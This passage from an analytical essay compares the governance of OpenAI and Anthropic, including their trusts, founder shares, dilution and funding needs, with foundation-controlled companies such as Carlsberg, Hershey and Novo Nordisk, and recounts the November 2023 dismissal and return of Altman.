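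The founders' power may not last. If fewer than three of them remain at the company for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins. The founders' and employees' special shares then disappear without payment, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The trust's share has no expiry date. Once the founders' shares are gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover.

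The trust is therefore weakest while the founders are still running the company. Danish law, by contrast, requires a foundation to be independent of its founder from the start. Anthropic's founders may care more about safety than any trustee would, and the arrangement protects the company from impatient investors in the meantime. But the trust cannot do much to correct the founders if their employees support them.

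Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). That day Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the company's systems were safe, and not to bend to business or political pressure (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). If he broke this promise, the trust could replace its four directors with people who would hold him to it, unless the founders and employees stepped in.

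### Comparison with the older cases

| Feature | Older example | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term limits | Hershey: ten years, with one possible extra year | None in the attorneys general's terms | No limit known |
| Notice to an official | Hershey: 30 days before a new trustee or large property deal | 21 days before a change of control, mission or appointment rights | None known |
| Entrenched purpose | Denmark: the regulator must approve changes to a foundation's charter | The foundation must approve changes to the company's mission | In the company's charter; binds directors even if the trust's share changes hands |
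| Separate boards | Denmark: most foundation directors should stay off the company board | At least two must stay off it | No trustee sits on it |
| Outside supervisor | Denmark: the Business Authority | Two attorneys general | None for the trust |
| Staff voice | The Guardian: a journalist on the trust's board | None in the terms | Employees' shares vote on limited matters |
| Outside body that chooses members | Carlsberg: a scientific academy | None | None |

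OpenAI has adopted the features that depend on a public official. Its purpose is also harder to change than that of the Scott Trust, where four or five shareholders can rewrite the constitution without warning anyone. But its boards still overlap heavily. On a foundation board of ten, the Danish recommendation would keep at least six members off the company's board, while OpenAI promised to keep off two. The attorneys general could have asked for a majority to stay off it. Their terms also don't limit directors' pay or length of service.

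Anthropic's strengths and weaknesses are almost the reverse of OpenAI's. None of its trustees are directors, so the two bodies are more separate than at Hershey, Mozilla or Novo Nordisk. Complete separation can leave a controlling body ignorant of the business. The trustees' advisory role should reduce that danger, as should the right to notice of some major decisions that the 2023 design gave them.

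Anthropic's trust lacks a supervisor. It is legally a non-charitable purpose trust, as the old Scott Trust was, so an attorney general's authority over charities does not extend to it. In 2023 Anthropic said that the company and large, long-standing shareholders could enforce the trust agreement. Those shareholders might sue trustees who cost them money, but they would have little reason to sue trustees who neglected safety.

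Neither developer has given an outside body a say in who joins its foundation board or trust. Anthropic is consulted about new trustees, so it has some influence over who supervises it. A scientific academy, like the one at Carlsberg, could choose one or two board members or trustees at either developer without giving investors or politicians any power.

Some features of the older precedents would suit AI developers badly. Hershey's ten-year term limit, for example, is too long for this industry. Anthropic was founded only in 2021, so such a limit could not yet have removed anyone. A limit of five or six years would be more useful.

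Copying the Guardian's seat for a journalist would be riskier. Guardian journalists own no shares in the newspaper, so their representative has no money at stake when the trust gives up profit. Many employees of AI developers hold valuable shares, and a representative they chose might put the share price first. Anthropic has given its staff a voice, but apparently to check the trustees rather than the managers. A staff seat could work if its holder had to give up any shares, or had no vote but had the right to raise safety concerns with the foundation's board or the trust.

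### The Ben & Jerry's objection

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School think insulation from investors is dangerous in itself, whereas all of these comparisons treat it as worth protecting. Their 2026 paper, *AI corporate governance and Ben & Jerry's risk*, describes the people who control OpenAI and Anthropic as self-appointed guardians who decide how much of other people's money to give up for a mission. Critics usually worry that such guardians will give in to commercial pressure, but according to Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026), Fried and Reiter worry that they will go too far and damage both the investors and the mission.

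Their main example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to give Ben & Jerry's its own board to protect its social mission. Independent directors who chose their own successors controlled that board. Disagreements stayed private until 2021, when Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-controlled territories and would not renew its Israeli partner's licence.

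More than 30 American states had laws against boycotts of Israel, and several sold their Unilever investments. New York State's pension fund sold $111 million of shares. According to Altiorem's summary of the paper, *AI corporate governance and Ben & Jerry's risk*, Unilever quickly lost almost $10 billion in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream, so sales continued and the board had no further say in them. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble", because the investors lost money and the board achieved the opposite of what it wanted. They see the same pattern in OpenAI's failed dismissal of Altman.

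They also argue that OpenAI's foundation differs from those that have controlled Hershey and Novo Nordisk for decades without ruining investors, because those foundations want profits, as the investors do, while OpenAI's has a safety mission.

The Ben & Jerry's case is weaker evidence of the size of the danger. Unilever sold hundreds of products, and a fall of $10 billion over a short period may reflect other news about the company. Ben & Jerry's board also had much less power than a controlling foundation. It had authority over the brand's social mission, but Unilever owned the business and could transfer the Israeli rights without the board's agreement. OpenAI's managers could not bypass the foundation so easily, because they need its approval to sell a material part of the assets. The episode may show that guardians of a mission fail when they are only partly insulated from the owner,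 which would be a reason to give them either more power or none.

Defenders of mission control also dispute who bears the risk. Investors in OpenAI and Anthropic choose to buy the shares. Anthropic told them about the trust and the founders' votes on the first page of its filing, and warned that its purpose might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. If an unsafe system caused a disaster, most of the victims would never have agreed to the risk. Defenders therefore argue that ordinary governance is not equipped for such dangers. Eldar and Ørberg, who fear investors' influence most, see insulation from it as the reason to have a controlling body at all.

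Investors did not seem very worried in November 2026, when Anthropic's shares opened 34 per cent above their offer price. They may have thought that the trustees were unlikely to do anything costly, or that the founders would stop them.

Fried and Reiter prefer arrangements with a "kill switch", which lets a large majority of investors end the guardians' power. They credit Anthropic with having one, and accept that it may make the guardians less effective at protecting safety. That is a serious drawback, because investors would be most likely to use the switch when a safety decision was expensive, whether or not it was right.

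Board members who choose their own successors need someone who can correct them. At Hershey that was an attorney general, and in Denmark it is a regulator, neither of whom gains when the company's share price rises. OpenAI's foundation already answers to two such officials.

Investors held Anthropic's switch when Fried and Reiter described it, before the listing, but the founders and employees now seem to hold it. They have as much reason as any investor to care about the share price, but many of them also joined the company because of its mission, and no one can predict from the share structure which motive would prevail in a dispute with the trustees.

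## Dependence on outside capital as the limit of the precedents

A controlling body may have the legal power it needs but be unable to use it because the company would run out of money if investors objected. The older enterprises rarely face this problem, because most pay for growth out of profits, savings or income from steady customers. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, together secured about $300 billion from investors in 2026.

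### How the older enterprises pay for growth

Novo Nordisk made a net profit of 101 billion kroner in 2024 and spent 47 billion kroner, or about $7 billion, on factories and equipment. The profit was calculated after deducting research costs, so sales of existing drugs also paid for work on new ones. That year Novo Holdings bought Catalent, an American company that makes drugs for other firms, for $16.5 billion. Novo Holdings sold three of Catalent's factories to Novo Nordisk for $11 billion, much of which Novo Nordisk borrowed. Neither company needed to sell shares to the public.

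Novo Holdings could help Novo Nordisk because it has other investments. It made €2.8 billion in income and returns in 2025, according to BioSpace, even though its assets fell by about a third. A foundation with money of its own can support its company in a bad year, so the company doesn't have to accept an outside investor's terms.

Danish foundation-owned companies also tend to borrow less than Danish firms in general, as Thomsen and colleagues found in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*. Low debt protects a foundation's control because lenders can attach conditions to a loan without owning any shares.

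The Guardian can draw on the Scott Trust's endowment, and Mozilla has saved enough to survive for a while without Google, its main customer.

A company that takes no outside capital can grow only as fast as its profits and savings allow. That is usually fast enough for a brewery, but an AI developer that waited to earn the money for its next data centre would probably fall behind rivals that sold shares to build theirs.

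### What OpenAI and Anthropic need

In March 2026 OpenAI agreed to raise $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round*, whose title gives the sums in Singapore dollars, Amazon promised $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each. These three companies promised 90 per cent of the money. OpenAI had by then said it would spend more than $1.4 trillion on data centres and other infrastructure over the coming years.

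OpenAI went back to investors that autumn. It hoped for up to $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion but raised $15 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, which relays a CNBC report. In the third quarter OpenAI had revenue of about $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, which excludes $2.6 billion in shares paid to employees. The new money would cover about four months of adjusted losses at that rate.

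In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing, which it expects in 2027. Investors told Reuters that the company needed cash in case weak markets delayed the listing, according to *OpenAI seeks to accelerate fundraising ahead of Anthropic IPO, sources say* in The Straits Times.

Anthropic is in a stronger position. Mowshowitz calculates from its filing that it had raised $141 billion before its listing and still had $131 billion of it, and that it had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. It raised $65 billion of the $141 billion in May, at a valuation of $965 billion, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI reportedly in talks for USD 30 bln raise ahead of IPO* (2026). The listing raised another $79.4 billion in November, and Anthropic planned to sell a further $26 billion of shares privately to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according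 to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

Anthropic does not need this money to cover losses, but it has promised to spend far more than it has. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. The cash held before the listing, the listing proceeds and the private sales total about $236 billion, or 30 per cent of the $800 billion. Customers or new investors will have to provide the rest.

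| Operating company | Main sources of money | Recent figures |
|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk | Profits, some debt | Net profit of 101bn kroner and capital spending of 47bn kroner in 2024 |
| The Guardian's parent company | Readers, advertisers, endowment | Cash outflow of £17m in the year to March 2026 |
| Mozilla | Mostly Google | Royalties of $495m in 2023 |
| OpenAI | Investors and customers | Adjusted operating loss of $10.9bn in one quarter; $137bn of funding agreed in 2026 |
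| Anthropic | Investors and customers | Cash flow of +$3.9bn in half a year; about $170bn of funding since May 2026 |

No charity is rich enough to fund an AI developer the way the Scott Trust funds the Guardian. The trust's endowment could support the newspaper for decades but would cover OpenAI's losses for about two weeks.

### The arithmetic of dilution

When a company sells new shares, everyone who buys none of them ends up with a smaller fraction of the company. This is called dilution. Suppose a foundation holds a fraction *s* of the shares, and in each funding round the company sells new shares that make up a fraction *d* of the enlarged total. After *n* rounds the foundation's stake is

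*s* × (1 − *d*)ⁿ

A foundation whose shares carry ten votes each, when all other shares carry one, needs more than one eleventh (9.1 per cent) of the company's shares for a majority of the votes. With *k* votes a share it needs more than 1/(*k* + 1), which is 50 per cent with ordinary shares and 4.8 per cent with twenty votes a share.

The table starts from the 26 per cent that the OpenAI Foundation received in 2025 and imagines that its shares carried ten votes each.

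| Rounds | Stake if each round sells 20% | Votes with ten-vote shares | Stake if each round sells 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.0% | 77.8% | 26.0% |
| 1 | 20.8% | 72.4% | 24.2% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 66.6% | 22.5% |
| 3 | 13.3% | 60.6% | 20.9% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 54.4% | 19.4% |
| 5 | 8.5% | 48.2% | 18.1% |

If a foundation started with full ownership and every round sold 20 per cent of the company, it would lose its majority in the fourth round. The share structure that has protected Hershey's trust for decades might protect an AI developer's foundation for only a few years.

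Recent rounds have diluted existing owners less than that, because the companies' valuations are so high. OpenAI sold about 14 per cent of the company in its March round and about 1 per cent in its autumn round. Anthropic's listing and private sales together came to about 7 per cent. If a company sold 7 per cent in every round, a foundation that started with 26 per cent, in shares with ten votes each, would keep its majority of the votes for fourteen rounds.

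The OpenAI Foundation's stake would now be about 22 per cent if it bought no shares in either round and all the promised money went into new shares. At the latest valuation, that stake would be worth about $275 billion, more than twice its value in October 2025. When a company issues new shares at rising prices, a charity that owns part of it can become richer while losing voting power.

OpenAI and Anthropic avoid the problem by separating the right to appoint directors from the size of the holder's stake. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, which summarises the company's prospectus, says the votes of Anthropic's trust and founders "will not be diluted or reduced".

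Dilution still matters a little at OpenAI because shareholders can remove a director by a two-thirds vote. If the foundation's stake fell to 8.5 per cent, holders of 73 per cent of the other shares could remove a director against its wishes, but the foundation would still choose the replacement.

A nonprofit can therefore keep a bare right to appoint directors through any number of funding rounds. OpenAI's nonprofit already had that right in 2023, when it tried to use its control of the company.

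### November 2023 at OpenAI

Three of the nonprofit's six directors worked at the company. Altman ran it with Greg Brockman, its president, who also chaired the board, and Ilya Sutskever was its chief scientist. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, did not work there. Altiorem notes that the directors' only obligation was to the mission. Microsoft had committed up to $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

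On Friday 17 November the other four directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. Altiorem attributes the decision to concerns about safety, and Eldar and Ørberg attribute it to his commercial strategy, but the directors mentioned neither in their statement. Microsoft heard about the decision shortly before the public did. Brockman resigned the same day.

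Investors and senior employees spent the weekend trying to bring Altman back. On Sunday night the directors refused and appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

On Monday employees published a letter threatening to join both men at Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated them. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone at OpenAI. About 700 of the 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier.

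Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined the board.

| Party | What OpenAI depended on it for | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Money and the computers that ran OpenAI's models | Hire the staff and continue their work under its licence to OpenAI's technology |
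| Employees | The knowledge needed to build and run the models | Leave together |
| Altman | The confidence of employees and investors | Lead a rival group |
| The nonprofit's board | The legal authority to choose who ran the company | Refuse to reinstate Altman and risk losing nearly all the staff |

Microsoft and the employees needed each other. The employees could not easily have continued their work without an employer that had money and thousands of advanced chips, and Microsoft's offer would have achieved little if only Altman and Brockman had accepted it. Microsoft was also unusually well placed to make the offer because it already had a licence to use OpenAI's models.

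Many employees had a financial reason to want Altman back. They expected to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and his dismissal put that deal at risk. Many also trusted Altman more than the board, and one cannot tell from the letter how much each motive mattered.

The directors made their position worse by having no permanent successor ready and giving employees little reason to think the dismissal was necessary. A board with a documented complaint and a respected candidate might have kept more of the staff. The episode is therefore good evidence that legal control can fail when a company depends on people who oppose its board, but weaker evidence that it always fails in those conditions.

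More cash would have solved only part of the problem. If OpenAI had owned its computers and had enough money to operate for two years, Microsoft would have had less influence over it. But any other rich technology company could still have offered its staff jobs.

### Investors who are also suppliers

OpenAI now gets money from many more investors, so no single one has the position that Microsoft had in 2023. Several also supply what it needs to operate. Under the March agreement, OpenAI will use two gigawatts of computing capacity running on Amazon's own chips, and Amazon becomes the only outside cloud provider for Frontier, OpenAI's service for companies that use AI agents. Microsoft remains the exclusive cloud provider for the service developers use to access OpenAI's models, according to Verdict's *OpenAI closes $122bn funding round at $852bn valuation* (2026).

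Amazon's money also comes with a condition. Amazon will pay $35 billion of its $50 billion only if OpenAI lists its shares or achieves artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can match people at most kinds of work. The foundation could lawfully postpone the listing while its safety committee examined a new model, but OpenAI might then have to wait for more than a quarter of the money it had announced in March. Amazon may have set the condition only so that it could sell its shares, but the condition would still give OpenAI a financial reason not to delay the listing for a safety review.

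Anthropic's business partners mostly hold non-voting shares, according to its filing. This keeps Google, Microsoft and Nvidia from gaining votes as they invest more, but Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI in 2023 either. A supplier's influence comes mainly from its ability to withhold chips and data centres, so its shareholding is not a good measure of its power.

Customers could have similar influence. Five customers provided 25 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*. That is less concentrated than Mozilla's revenue, about three-quarters of which came from Google. But Anthropic has committed to paying for computing power for years to come, and delaying a model would not reduce those bills.

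### How the Carlsberg Foundation made room for investors

Carlsberg is the best evidence that a company can raise large sums of outside capital and remain under foundation control. For decades, its foundation's charter required the foundation to own at least 51 per cent of the shares. If the brewery issued new shares, the foundation had to buy about half of them, so the foundation's wealth limited how much the brewery could raise.

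In 2007 the Carlsberg Foundation changed its charter, with the authorities' approval, so that it had to keep only 25 per cent of the shares, as long as it also had 51 per cent of the votes. The following year Carlsberg and Heineken bought the British brewer Scottish & Newcastle for £7.8 billion and divided it. Carlsberg's part included the half of a large Russian beer business that it did not already own.

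To help pay for this, Carlsberg issued new shares worth about 30 billion kroner, doubling the number of its shares. Under the old charter the foundation would have had to find more than 15 billion kroner to keep its 51 per cent. Instead it bought a smaller part of the issue, and its stake fell to about 30 per cent. All the new shares were of the class with fewer votes, so the foundation kept about three-quarters of the votes.

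The 2013 amendment removed the 25 per cent minimum but still required the foundation to hold 51 per cent of the votes. If the foundation held all the ten-vote shares and no others, it could meet that requirement with 9.4 per cent of the company.

Novonesis is a more recent example. Novozymes, a maker of industrial enzymes, formed it in January 2024 by merging with Chr. Hansen, another Danish biotechnology company, and paid with new shares. After the merger, Novo Holdings had about a quarter of the company but more than half of the votes. Chr. Hansen's shareholders accepted a minority of the votes because they expected the merged company to be worth more.

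These cases show that investors will buy shares in a company they cannot control, which refutes the strongest claim about outside capital. But the outside-investor problem that Eldar and Ørberg describe hardly arises at a brewery, where the foundation wants profits too. Carlsberg was also already selling beer when it needed a large sum, needed it only once, and could repay its loans from its profits. OpenAI needs its investors to keep providing money, and its foundation may one day ask them to forgo profits for safety.

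The two developers have raised much larger sums than Carlsberg did while giving investors little control. Nobody yet knows how those investors will behave after a controlling body makes an expensive decision against their wishes.

### Weak rights in a falling market

Anthropic listed during a mild downturn. The technology-heavy Nasdaq had fallen more than 11 per cent since early October. Investors still paid $83 a share, above the planned range of $70 to $78, even though the founders and the trust together control the election of every director.

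Anthropic strengthened its insiders' position while preparing to list. The first draft of its filing had no special share for the founders and left control with the trust. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) found that the founders' 50.1 per cent of the votes first appeared in a later draft.

This is good evidence that investors will accept weak rights from a company they badly want to own, but it is less informative about a company in trouble. Anthropic had $131 billion in the bank and could have postponed the sale if investors had demanded more power, while a company that needed the money to pay its next data-centre bill could not have waited.

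That autumn, OpenAI raised half of what it had sought, at a lower valuation. Investors were worried about AI valuations in general, and some were probably saving money for Anthropic's shares. There is no sign that the foundation's powers were the reason.

Dilution gets worse when a company's share price falls. If its existing shares are worth $1.25 trillion, it can raise $100 billion by selling 7.4 per cent of the enlarged company. If they are worth $400 billion, it must sell 20 per cent to raise the same sum. At 20 per cent a round, a foundation with ten-vote shares would lose its voting majority in five rounds.

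Some investors have contracts that protect them from dilution, usually by giving them extra shares if the company later sells new ones at a low price. Other owners are then diluted more. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that Anthropic's charter contained protections of this general kind before the company listed. They applied to certain share issues that a director chosen by investors had not approved. If OpenAI's investors have similar protection, a funding round at a low share price could reduce the foundation's stake further than the simple formula suggests.

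Investors can also ask for changes to a company's structure, as they did at OpenAI even while AI companies' valuations were rising. In 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion investment but could reduce its contribution if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI had previously capped investors' returns so that profits beyond the cap would go to the mission. Eldar and Ørberg note that the restructuring removed those limits. The foundation kept control only after two attorneys general intervened.

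Voting rights written into a company's documents can be lost within weeks when the company urgently needs money that investors won't provide. In August 2019 the office-rental company WeWork was losing heavily and planned a listing that would give its founder, Adam Neumann, 20 votes a share. Investors objected, and he accepted ten votes a share, then three when he resigned as chief executive in September. WeWork still had to withdraw the listing, and in October SoftBank rescued the company and Neumann left the board. Investors also distrusted Neumann's conduct, and he had no charitable mission to protect, so the case is only a partial guide to foundation-controlled companies.

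Carlsberg had better luck with its timing. Investors bought its new shares for 400 kroner each in June 2008, and by the end of the year, after the financial crisis, the price was below 200. The investors could do little because they had few votes and Carlsberg already had their money. Shareholders with weak rights have little influence over a company until it asks them for more money.

In a severe downturn, OpenAI would probably have to ask outside investors for more money. The downturn might delay its listing, and with it the $35 billion promised by Amazon, when that money would be hardest to replace. The foundation could offer little help because its OpenAI shares and rights to shares, worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), would lose value along with the company.

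If the company became insolvent, its creditors would rank ahead of all its shareholders, and a court could approve a sale that the foundation opposed. The right to appoint directors would then be worth very little. An investor offering a rescue could ask the foundation to give up some of its board appointments or its safety committee's power to stop a release. The foundation's directors might agree in good faith, because they could do more for the mission with weaker rights over a working company than with full control of a bankrupt one.
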